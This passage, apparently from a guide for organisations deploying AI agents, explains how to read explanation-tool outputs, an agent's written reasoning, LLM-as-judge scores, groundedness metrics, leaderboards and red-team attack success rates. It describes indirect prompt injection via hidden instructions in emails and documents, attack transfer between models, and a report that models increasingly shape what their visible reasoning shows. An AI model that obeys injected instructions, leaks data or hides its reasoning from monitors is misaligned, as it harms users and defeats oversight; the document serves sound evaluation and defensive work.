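The 2020 study had no comparison group working without an explanation tool. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added one in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They gave 119 practitioners the same census data, with some of the same faults, and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Some participants had GAM or SHAP charts, others had an interactive dashboard from Microsoft or Google, and a control group had only ordinary programming tools.

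| Group | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers | Hints used, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 19.7 | 59% | 3.1 |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44% | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 1.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 3.2 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |

The groups with tools were faster but scored 15 to 18 percentage points lower. Their scores were also very low in absolute terms. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would average 40%. The researchers attributed the result to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. Some wrong options looked right at a glance at the chart, and many participants chose them. The dashboards were meant to encourage closer study, but users found them tiring and did no better.

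Part of the difference in time has a simpler cause, since the control group had to find or write code for charts that the other groups had from the start. The control group also had some access to explanations, because the hint for at least one question contained the chart that the other groups had already seen. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with ones that people had to work for, which suggests that the work itself was useful. Extra hints alone can't explain the control group's lead, because the dashboard users took just as many.

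Experience did not protect people from settling for plausible answers in this experiment, and the newest study from Kaur's group indicates that it changes the kind of mistake they make. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP on passenger data from the Titanic. Novices tended to treat the charts as the truth about the data, while experts tested their own hypotheses first and often set SHAP aside. When the charts revealed signs of bias, several experts blamed SHAP, though the bias came from the data or the model. Only two recognized that SHAP had helped to expose it. The novices scored slightly higher on the final questions, 81% against 74%, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The experts were also young, as all 23 participants were between 21 and 30.

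### When explanation methods disagree

Many data scientists try to guard against a misleading explanation by getting a second one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who used explanation methods. Almost always, 22 of them ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They were concerned when the most important features were different, came in a different order or pushed in opposite directions, but not when only the raw numbers differed, because the methods use different scales. One data scientist had seen a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy counting toward the refusal and another showed it counting against.

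Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into metrics. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three features in common score 0.6. Rank agreement counts only the features in the same position in both lists. The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. Agreement was much higher in some other cases, such as when KernelSHAP and another method, LIME, explained decisions about images.

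Finally, they showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, about half of them from industry, and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. The explanations were for a model that predicted whether COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, would rate a defendant high or low risk. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know how to decide. If the example of x1 and x2 is typical, many of these choices had no right answer. The two explanations in that example disagree because they answer different questions, so a person has to decide which question matters before choosing between them.

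*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods disagree about it less often. This may spare users some confusion, but it also makes agreement between two methods weaker evidence that either is right, because the developer may have trained for it.

Practitioners still lack a settled way to choose an explanation method or check its output. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, July 2026) surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc explanations in a recent project and who named 40 different methods between them. Eighteen had picked theirs partly because it was easy to use or well documented and 16 because it was popular, while ten cited rigorous research behind it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Five had not checked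 but expected their explanations to be correct because the explanations matched their existing beliefs. The results reflect researchers more than companies, since 24 of the 34 worked in academia and only six in industry.

Deployers get limited help from research. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 recent explanation papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method, and only 11% included a study with users.

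### Explanations as a way to find bugs

The same survey contains the best recent evidence in favor of explanations. Eighteen of the 34 respondents had used them to debug or improve a model. Fifteen said explanations had helped significantly with their goals in general, and 11 said they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been readier to respond, and that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misread. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), an interview study with ten practitioners, adds evidence from observation. Most participants successfully used an explanation tool to answer questions about a model, although they struggled with some of the background concepts. The study stresses the value of a well-designed tutorial, even for experienced people.

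The explanations also helped some people in the census experiments. Four of the eleven data scientists questioned the spike at age 38, which they might never have found in a table of thousands of rows. In the survey, a participant with only two months of machine learning experience worried about the same spike. The GAM charts were easier to read than the SHAP charts, and GAM users were more skeptical when the charts were false. So explanations can help people find bugs, especially people who know what the scores mean and have a reason to look for problems.

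Explanations can't show that a model has no bugs left. An engineer can investigate a strange spike in a chart and confirm a fault, even if the chart doesn't represent the model faithfully. A chart with nothing strange in it is much weaker evidence, because the model may have a fault that this kind of chart doesn't show or that the viewer explained away. A vendor who reports that engineers used SHAP to find and fix three faults has described useful work, but one who offers a SHAP chart as proof that a model is safe has claimed more than the method can support. In the fairness-toolkit study, a dashboard similarly reassured one participant without showing that the model was fair.

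### An agent's written reasoning

Someone buying an agent will seldom see a SHAP chart. The explanation they are most likely to see is the agent's own written reasoning, a running account of what it is doing and why. This account can sound coherent without reflecting what produced the action, a risk that Moshkovitz and colleagues note for generative models in general. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

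The institute also found that no other oversight method can yet fully replace visible reasoning, so a buyer has good reason to ask for it. It is most useful alongside a record of what the agent did. If an agent writes that it confirmed a customer's identity before changing an address, the buyer can check the log of its tool calls to see whether it ran the identity check. A missing check is a fault, but a logged check doesn't establish that the agent would have left the address alone if the check had failed. To learn that, someone has to run the agent with a customer who fails the check.

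## Reading an evaluation score for a product built on a language model

An agent's account of its reasoning covers one task, so to learn how the agent usually behaves, a deployer has to run it on many tasks and summarize the results, often as a score. A vendor that reports "92% on a safety benchmark" may have tested the whole agent or only the language model inside it.

### Testing a model and testing a product

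A language model takes in text and produces text. A product built on one adds instructions, document search, filters, an interface and, if it is an agent, tools and permissions. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish model-level evaluation, which tests the model alone, from product-level evaluation, which tests the complete system in the setting where people use it.

Suppose an employer builds an assistant to answer staff questions about parental leave, using a model with an excellent reading comprehension score. The search function fetches the 2019 policy instead of the current one, and the model summarizes it accurately. Staff get wrong answers even though the model performed well at the skill the benchmark measures. A product can also be safer than its model. A model may write a command that deletes a database, but an agent with read-only access can't carry it out. Some teams in *Measuring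 Agents in Production* (2025), a study of agents that companies already use, relied on such restrictions.

Public benchmarks mostly test models. None of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed reported running a comprehensive public benchmark suite on their product, though several consulted public rankings to narrow their choice of model. One called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the team's purposes. Of the 20 agents that *Measuring Agents in Production* examined in depth, 15 had no benchmark set. Their teams compared versions with live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in use. The other five teams built their own test sets, mostly from logs, support tickets and existing test cases.

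Even a relevant benchmark score is hard to interpret on its own. One engineer told Hardy and colleagues that a score is like body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health. Another participant asked what a buyer should make of models that score 70% to 80% on legal questions. Those scores might be impressive if human lawyers score 60%, but still too low for a job that needs 99%. Companies also define safety differently, which makes safety scores harder to interpret. One participant who built safety benchmarks couldn't use public ones because their employer had its own safety policy.

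### Where the scores come from

A benchmark works well when a program can check each output, as when code is run against tests. But most products built on language models produce free text, and a question may have many acceptable answers.

Some teams therefore ask users to rate the answers, typically with a thumbs up or thumbs down. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024), a study of product teams at Microsoft, reports that very few users respond. The teams also counted how often users tried a suggestion and kept it, and how often the model apologized. A thumbs down doesn't identify which of several possible errors occurred, as a participant who worked on legal research pointed out in van der Maden and colleagues' study. Users may also miss errors. When one team tested a voice system for cars, the model sometimes did something only loosely related to the request, which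 delighted the user even though the developers considered it a bug. And a customer who doesn't know that an agent has sent their data to a stranger has no reason to give a thumbs down.

Experts can catch errors that users miss. A lawyer can check whether a cited case supports an argument, and a clinician can spot a wrong word that reverses a diagnosis. But experts are expensive and slow, and a product may handle hundreds of thousands of questions. Many teams now give part of the checking to another language model, a method known as LLM-as-judge.

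### When a language model does the marking

The judge model receives a scoring guide, the user's question, the product's answer and sometimes the documents the product consulted. It returns a score, often with a short reason. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 52% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods used a model as judge, 74% had people check outputs, and many did both.

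A model judge with a precise scoring guide can agree very closely with a human marker. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) had a model mark agents' work against detailed criteria for each task. The model agreed with human judgments on 96% of 941 decisions, and its decisions differed from the human's about as often as they differed between two runs of the model. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concluded that model judges are a workable alternative to people for basic quality and security assessments, although it did not test whether an attacker could fool the judge.

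Judges agree with humans less often when the question is vaguer or the setting changes. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), one judge matched a human on 98.4% of decisions about whether a claim was faithful to the reference material, but on only 76% of decisions about quality. In *SimXAI* (2026), agreement on a single criterion was about 90% in one subject area and 76.6% in another. *BenGER* (2026), which tested the marking of German legal exercises, found that judges' scores for correct results correlated less with human scores when a language model had written the solution (0.62) than when a person had (0.76). This is a concern for anyone marking agents, because all their answers come from language models. A vendor's claim that "our judge agrees with humans 95% of the time" therefore holds only for the criterion, subject and kind of answer that the vendor checked.

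Several judges may also share a mistake. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, had three models and three people rate how comprehensive some legal analyses were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the people. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average. Because the people barely agreed, their average is an unreliable standard, and the study doesn't prove the models wrong. But a vendor can't establish accuracy by showing that three judges gave the same score.

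A judge model's high agreement with people can also be misleading when faults are rare. *EJAI* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about the environmental effects of data centers. The tool's makers had two judge models and human raters decide whether its sources supported each of 185 claims from its answers.

| Marker | Claims marked unsupported | Agreement with human raters |
|---|---|---|
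| GPT-4o | 3.8% | 90.0% |
| Human raters | 9.5% | 88.6% (with each other) |
| GPT-6-Astra | 13.5% | 85.1% |

GPT-4o agrees with the raters at least as often as they agree with each other, which makes it the better judge by the usual standard. But it marked only seven claims as unsupported, well under half the human rate. A program that approved every claim would match 90.5% of the human labels, slightly more than GPT-4o did. The tool's makers sensibly published both judges' figures. A deployer who plans to use a judge for safety should check what share of the human-flagged faults the judge also found, since overall agreement can be high even if it found none.

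An ordinary judge also can't fetch evidence missing from the material it is given, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of newer methods, notes. If an agent writes "I have updated your address", the judge can mark the sentence as clear and polite but can't check whether the agent changed the right customer's record. The survey covers judges that can run their own checks, such as looking in the database, before they decide.

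*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested a ready-made judging service from Amazon on interpretations of interviews with teachers. The judge roughly matched people's views of which models were better, but its scores differed a good deal from theirs in size and were often wrong on individual passages. The paper recommends using such judges to weed out weak models, not to replace human judgment. In the case studies of live agents in *Measuring Agents in Production*, every team that used a judge also used human review. Some had the judge send low-confidence answers to experts, who also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

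### What nineteen practitioners did

The 19 people in van der Maden and colleagues' study mostly built products on other companies' models, for uses including clinical records, legal research and creative writing. Some worked alone or nearly alone, and others worked for large corporations. The researchers identified ten practices from interviews held between February and May 2025.

| Practice | Example | Participants |
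|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | Trying out prompts and judging the replies by feel | 12 |
| User feedback | Watching people think aloud as they use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Having lawyers check legal accuracy | 15 |
| Automated tests | Scoring an answer's similarity to a model answer | 13 |
| Working out what to evaluate | Turning "useful" into "saves money or improves quality" | 14 |
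| Choosing metrics | Preferring numbers that colleagues can follow | 14 |
| Making methods reusable | Building an internal test platform | 11 |
| Getting colleagues to agree | Holding workshops on what a term means | 13 |
| Documenting | Writing cards that define each metric | 6 |
| Advocating | Arguing for a budget and for early involvement | 10 |

Only the first four of these practices test a product. The other six take place before or around the test and help explain how a team ends up with a particular score. The data scientist who chose F1 because it gave "one number" worked on content moderation. The team could have reported precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags), but it judged that two figures would not help its audience. It accepted that some readers wouldn't know what F1 was.

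A single score can hide which errors a system makes. Suppose that 300 posts break the rules. One system flags 200 of them and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.67. Another flags all 300, along with 150 harmless posts, so its precision is 0.67 and its recall is 1. Both have an F1 score of 0.8. The first leaves 100 abusive posts online and the second takes down 150 harmless ones, and a manager who sees only the F1 score can't choose between those harms. A single number does help a team track one system over time, and it's easier to discuss in a meeting. But the safety benchmark developer whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed rarely reported one, because one measure often improved as another got worse. This frustrated coworkers who wanted a single target.

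Another participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study, who worked on AI governance for a maker of case management software, said she called a meeting to settle what a team should evaluate. She found that designers, product managers and engineers were all talking about different things. They eventually chose groundedness, meaning whether the documents the customer provided support the answer. Product managers found it the easiest option to understand, and people rejected it least. Those are good reasons to choose a metric that a team will use, but they have little to do with which errors would hurt a customer most.

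### What a groundedness score of 0.5 means

A groundedness score of 0.5 can mean that the documents fully support half of the answers and don't support the other half at all. It can also mean that every answer mixes supported and unsupported statements equally, or that a judge gave every answer the middle mark. A buyer needs to know which, because users can learn to distrust one kind of answer but can't easily pick out the unsupported half of every answer.

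The score also leaves out whether the documents are right and whether the user should see them. Imagine an assistant in a benefits office. The limit for appeals was recently cut from 30 days to 14, but the office's handbook still gives the old figure. The assistant gives four answers:

| Answer | Grounded in the files? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days to appeal" | Yes, in the old handbook | The client misses the deadline |
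| "You have 14 days to appeal" | No, the model learned this elsewhere | The client appeals in time |
| Gives a client's new address to a violent former partner | Yes, in the client's file | The client is in danger |
| Refuses to give the address | No document supports the refusal | The client stays safe |

Two of the four answers are grounded, so the score is 0.5, and those two are the harmful ones. An engineer who raised the score to 1 by making the assistant stick to its files would make it more dangerous. This example is contrived, and some judges leave refusals out of the calculation. But Amazon's judging service also scores groundedness (which it calls faithfulness), correctness and harmfulness separately, according to the Amazon definitions that Han and colleagues reproduce.

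A product can score higher on groundedness than on correctness. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions from policy documents. Human raters scored its answers from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.63 for groundedness (82% of the maximum) but only 1.24 for correctness (62%). The model judge's average was close to theirs for groundedness, at 1.67, but higher for correctness, at 1.44. On individual answers, its agreement with the raters about correctness was only slightly better than chance.

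A score of 0.5 is still a useful warning. If clients have no other source for a deadline or a payment, an assistant that invents half of what it tells them is unfit for the job, and the team should find out why before anyone relies on it. A high score is much weaker evidence of safety. It doesn't measure whether the assistant discloses information to the wrong person or obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document, and it doesn't cover anything an agent does besides writing answers. The most useful addition would be a list of the unsupported statements, sorted by what would happen if someone acted on them.

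### From a score to a decision

The governance specialist asked colleagues what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5. The developers didn't want to answer, and the best reply she got was "we'll monitor for trends". When she asked whether the company would pull the product if the scores were bad, nobody answered. She concluded that the team was collecting data without a plan and might ignore results it didn't like.

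Van der Maden and colleagues call this difficulty the results-actionability gap, meaning that teams gather evaluation data but can't turn it into improvements. They found the gap in 17 of their 19 interviews, more often than any other challenge. Ten participants had trouble agreeing on the purpose of an evaluation, 13 had trouble defining what counts as good, 13 didn't know which method to use, and ten faced technical or staffing obstacles.

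Part of the gap comes from vague results. One team tested a training chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronizing. The team accepted this but couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the instructions, the length of the replies or the chatbot's whole manner. Precise scores can be just as unhelpful. A low score may come from the prompt, the model, its settings, the search function or the way these interact. With six components and only two options for each, there are 64 combinations to test. One participant said that a score of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to act on without knowing its cause, and another sometimes found it easier to start from scratch.

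The governance specialist's unanswered question was about withdrawing the product. A team can withdraw a product without knowing the cause of a fault, though it must find the cause before it can repair the product. If half of an assistant's statements about benefits are unsupported, the company can switch it off the same day. This team had no criterion for withdrawal and nobody with the authority to apply one.

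Another participant, a data scientist at a large company, said that when evaluators point out a problem late in development without having a solution, the response is, "Nope! We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The company then has known faults that nobody will ever pay to fix. A vendor in this position could still truthfully say that it tested the product before launch.

The gap's name is new, but the paper acknowledges that the difficulty of tracing a fault through connected components is older. The figure of 17 also covers experiences ranging from indifferent management to uncertainty about which setting to adjust, so it doesn't mean that 17 teams knowingly shipped faulty products. The paper's advice is mainly about diagnosis. It recommends changing one component at a time and writing down in advance how each is most likely to fail, how the team will notice and what it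 can adjust. The same data scientist used a more formal version, in which the team listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent, turned them into requirements and tied every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed which requirement the product had broken.

### The same problems at Microsoft and in research

Most of the people in van der Maden and colleagues' study had little support for evaluation. Microsoft has far more, but its product teams described many of the same problems to Nahar and colleagues. The researchers interviewed 26 people, then emailed a survey to 12,878 and received 332 responses, 182 of them about products built on language models. The response rate was below 3%, so the survey's percentages are a rough guide at best.

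Of those who answered, 76.6% reported spending manual effort on evaluation, 46.5% said teams picked metrics ad hoc, and 36.3% reported missing or inconsistent evaluation. About half (50.6%) had used language models as judges, but only 33.8% had set up clear scoring guides, and 65.6% said evaluations by language models were unreliable. Some teams even used a judge to check the syntax of code, which an ordinary program can do exactly.

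Van der Maden and colleagues misreport two of these survey figures. Their paper says that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, but 76.6% is the share of respondents who reported any manual effort. It also says that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms, but 36.3% is the share who reported a lack of proper evaluation. If specialists in evaluation can misread a percentage in a published paper, a sales team could easily do the same with an internal report.

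At Microsoft, a team must get approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before releasing any feature that uses a language model, and must apply again after a major change such as a new model. This rule settles a question that went unanswered at the case management company. Nahar and colleagues don't report how often the board has refused approval.

Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people who worked on systems that generate text and surveyed 61, most of them researchers, for *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*. Asked what made a text generator good, one participant named perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Defining quality as a metric in this way leaves no way to ask whether the metric is the right one. More than half of the respondents (54%) thought it good practice to use as many automatic metrics as possible, whereas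 Van der Maden and colleagues' participants tended to pick a few that they could act on or explain. It is easier to find a flattering score among many metrics, but also easier to miss a fault when using only a few.

Safety got little attention in the 2022 survey. About 37% of respondents thought their project had no adverse impacts. Only 30% systematically checked whether their system produced toxic language, and 20% measured other fairness and inclusion problems. Many of these systems were research prototypes that nobody planned to release, but as Zhou and colleagues note, prototypes sometimes end up in products.

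### Rankings that people use and distrust

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. Some rank models by their scores on fixed benchmarks. Others, known as arenas, show people two models' answers to the same prompt and rank models by how often people prefer their answers. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about these rankings, and all eight distrusted them. Seven said that companies could tune a model to do well on a fixed benchmark, and one brought up Meta's Llama 4. Meta had tested many private versions on a popular arena and submitted one that differed substantially from the model it released.

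According to the paper, all eight participants nevertheless used rankings as "weak priors", meaning rough starting points for narrowing the choice. This fits poorly with the paper's own counts, in which five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study and only three described using them to filter models. The paper better supports its finding that seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. Rankings may therefore have more influence than they seem to, since a colleague's recommendation may have started with a leaderboard.

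All eight participants preferred arenas to fixed benchmarks, partly because they found human votes easier to understand. One said that a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU, a well-known test of general knowledge, meant nothing to them. But voters in an arena choose the answer they like better, and they can't see whether a model would leak a customer's records. Five participants asked for separate scores for different tasks. The study had only eight participants, most of them doctoral students, so it can't show how common these habits are among researchers, let alone among companies that buy agents.

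Hardy and colleagues' participants gave more weight to poor scores than to good ones, but they disagreed about whether benchmarks determine any decisions. One described a very poor score as a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching it, because of a benchmark. The two worked in different settings, so both may be right, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a published score played any part in the vendor's decision to launch.

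### The dispute over vibe checks

A vibe check is an informal trial in which someone types a few prompts and judges the replies by feel. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all technical users. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from its benchmark scores. Professionals do it too. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 77% regularly read generated texts themselves, but only 38% of those people regularly used a formal method.

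One view is that vibe checks are a stopgap until better metrics arrive. Manual checking is slow, and two people may judge the same reply differently. Zhou and colleagues warn that the people who build a system may not resemble the people who use it. For example, the developers of the patronizing chatbot noticed nothing wrong until someone unlike them tried it. Of the 19 practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study, one called their own team's methods "not at all scientific", and 11 were trying to make their evaluations more systematic.

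Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are necessary because language models give varying answers to open-ended questions, people legitimately disagree about which answers are good, and a metric may miss what matters in a particular product. One participant called vibe checks "irreplaceable" as a first line of evaluation. Similarly, a policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that benchmarks go out of date with each new kind of model, while a person can always try the model.

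An experiment by Itzhak and colleagues gives this view some support. They used a language model to rewrite standard programming problems for different kinds of user, and had other models judge the answers from that user's point of view. For a simulated beginner, GPT-5.1 beat a smaller model on 3% of the original problems but on 77% of the personalized ones. When the problems were reworded without being personalized, GPT-5.1 won on 6%. So the better model can depend on who is asking, and a single ranking doesn't show this. But no real beginners took part, and the judges were language models with the weaknesses described above.

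The main evidence that vibe checks are necessary is that practitioners in several studies keep relying on them. But teams might also rely on them because they are short of time or never learned another method, and interviews can't easily separate these explanations. The success of model judges with detailed scoring guides suggests that some of the work can be automated, but somebody still has to decide what belongs in the guide. One participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study, who worked on an educational product, used vibe checks to do this, by examining the replies that felt wrong, working out why, and turning the reasons into criteria for a judge model.

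Trying a product by hand is a poor way to find out how often something goes wrong. If an agent leaks data in one of every 200 ordinary conversations, a person who tries 20 has less than a 10% chance of seeing a leak. A 95% chance would take about 600 conversations. A skilled tester who looks for leaks may find one much sooner, but still won't learn how common they are.

Better records would make an informal trial more useful, and it could still rely on personal judgment. The participant who built the creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each reply sounded like that character, and recorded a mark out of ten in a large spreadsheet. The marks were subjective, but a colleague could have looked up any reply and disagreed with its mark. A vendor who says staff "tried the agent extensively" should be able to produce a similar record, with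 the prompts, the replies, the version of the agent and the names of those who judged it.

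## Reading a red-team result or an attack success rate

A company can commission a red-team exercise to test how its agent copes with hostile people. The attackers may work by hand, run a stored set of hostile prompts, or have another language model write new ones. The company usually receives a list of weaknesses or an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieved their aim. Neither result means much unless the reader knows the conditions of the exercise.

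### Attackers, time and access

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude. It found three kinds of attackers, who worked under very different conditions.

| Attackers | Time | Usual access | Harms they tended to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen experts | Six to seven months in two cases | The model through a programming interface, sometimes without its safeguards | Those the experts considered most important, in some depth |
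| Crowdworkers or visitors to an event | About 30 to 50 minutes per task | The model through a programming interface | Those that were easy to produce |
| Other language models | As much as the computing budget allows | Usually the model's full internal parameters | Those that an automatic classifier could recognize |

Some crowdworkers repeatedly tested one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that take longer to provoke may have gone untested. A large total of hours can hide this problem. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers. That averages about 12 hours each, enough to try many ideas but far less than a determined criminal might spend.

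Testing an agent also requires more access than a chat window gives. Testers who can only write to the online shop's agent as customers can't find out what it does when a supplier's email contains hidden instructions. They need permission to send such an email and a log of what the agent did next. It also helps if the vendor tells them about the agent's instructions and defenses, which a criminal might need weeks to work out. The more help the testers had, the more reassuring it is if their attacks failed.

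The team also needs a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Most of the six exercises had a broad target such as "harmful" behavior. Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the harms they covered. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms people may disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms few would defend, such as leaks of private information. A shop buying an agent probably cares more about the second kind of harm.

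### Where the prompts and verdicts come from

Many red-team tests use stored sets of prompts. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) examine how people make and use these datasets. They interviewed 22 practitioners for 40 to 60 minutes each, basing their questions on the participants' published work. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The study is therefore better evidence about research datasets than about companies' private tests, though companies can download the research datasets too.

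People who reuse a dataset usually adopt its definition of harm, and the participants rarely questioned those definitions. One participant did, and removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how its makers had labeled them. An attack success rate from his version isn't comparable with a published HarmBench rate, even if both are reported under that name. Another participant found that BeaverTails, a popular set with more than 100 harmful actions, consisted mostly of rewordings of the same actions, so a model's resistance to them is much weaker evidence than resistance to 100 different requests would be.

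Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single exchanges, although other research has found that some models are much easier to break over several turns. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. One pointed out that only a professional can judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

It is often unclear whether an attack has succeeded. A model may refuse at first and then supply the harmful content in the same reply. It may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with made-up ones that would never work. Some testers would count this as a success because the model engaged with the request, while others would count only usable instructions. If an attack is meant to make an agent leak data, success might depend on whether the agent sent the data or only tried to, and on whether the user could have noticed.

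Few teams can check every reply by hand; one participant had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Most participants therefore used automatic classifiers or judge models, and eight included some human checking. One participant used three automatic judges, the simplest of which looked for harmful words, and complained that a model judge could score the same prompt differently between runs.

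A judge's mistakes can also cancel out in the total. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge misses half of them but wrongly flags 1% of the 980 failures. It will report about 20 successes, which is the right total, but only about half of them will be real. An engineer who works through that list will spend about half the time on false positives and won't see the ten successful attacks the judge missed.

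### Searching for weaknesses and estimating a rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of red teaming. Testers traditionally used it to find a system's weaknesses and the attacks that expose them. Increasingly, they also use it to produce attack success rates, which companies and researchers use to compare systems.

Finding weaknesses and estimating how often attacks succeed call for different methods. Someone searching for weaknesses should follow up whatever works. If a tester's third idea gets a customer's address out of a shop's AI agent, the tester may spend the afternoon on 60 variations of it, most of them successful. The team has learned a lot about one serious fault, but the day's success rate mainly reflects the tester's decision to pursue it. Likewise, a report of nine ways to extract data shows that nine weaknesses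 existed, but not how many remain or how often an attacker would succeed.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, before testers estimate an attack success rate, they must define success, the range of harmful goals from which they draw their attacks, the attackers' knowledge and resources, and a rule for combining repeated attempts. In medicine, they point out, nobody would compare three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, but they find that similar mismatches are common in published comparisons of attack success rates.

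An attack success rate can depend heavily on how the test counts repeated attempts. If every attack has a 2% chance of success each time someone tries it, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 18% for ten attempts and 64% for 50. One vendor could therefore report 2% and another 64% for equally secure agents. If instead 2% of attacks work every time and the rest never do, the rate is 2% for one attempt and still 2% after 50. A buyer whose agent will face persistent attackers needs to know which case is closer to the truth, so the vendor should report both the success rate per attempt and the share of attacks that worked at least once. When VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures in March 2026, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 didn't show how success rates changed with repeated attempts, and Google's documentation for Gemini 3 gave improvements over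 earlier models but no absolute rates.

The rate also depends on which model the attackers practiced on. The AI security company Gray Swan took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded in a competition and tried them on 13 models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the models, worked on each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. A vendor could therefore get a low rate by testing with attacks developed against a weaker system, even if an attacker who practiced on the vendor's own agent would succeed much more often.

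### What zero successes can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example of a clean result. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In auto mode, an automatic check reviews the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode with indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The firm used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode.

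The true success rate could still be above zero. The usual way to express this is a 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 720, the bound is 0.42%. The bound is approximately 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

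But the ten runs of a scenario may not be independent. If the agent recognizes a trick once, it will probably recognize it every time. In the extreme case, each scenario either always works or never works, so the nine repeats add no information. The test then has only 72 independent results, and the same formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or 4.1%, about ten times the first bound.

| What counts as independent | n | 95% upper bound |
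|---|---|---|
| Every run | 720 | 0.42% |
| Only the scenarios | 72 | 4.1% |

Which bound to use depends on the question. If the runs of each scenario differ only by chance, 0.42% is a fair upper limit on the average success rate from rerunning these same 72 scenarios. A buyer is more likely to care about new attacks of the same general kind, and for those 4.1% is the safer figure because it holds however similar the ten runs of a scenario are. Neither figure applies to a single scenario, where ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

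Both bounds treat the scenarios as a random sample of some larger set of attacks. Testers seldom choose attacks at random, and here they had optimized them against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, which probably made the attacks harder to resist than a random selection. The same attacks sometimes worked against an OpenAI model in a coding agent, succeeding in 5.83% of attempts with the agent's own automatic review and in 19.03% with its full-access setting.

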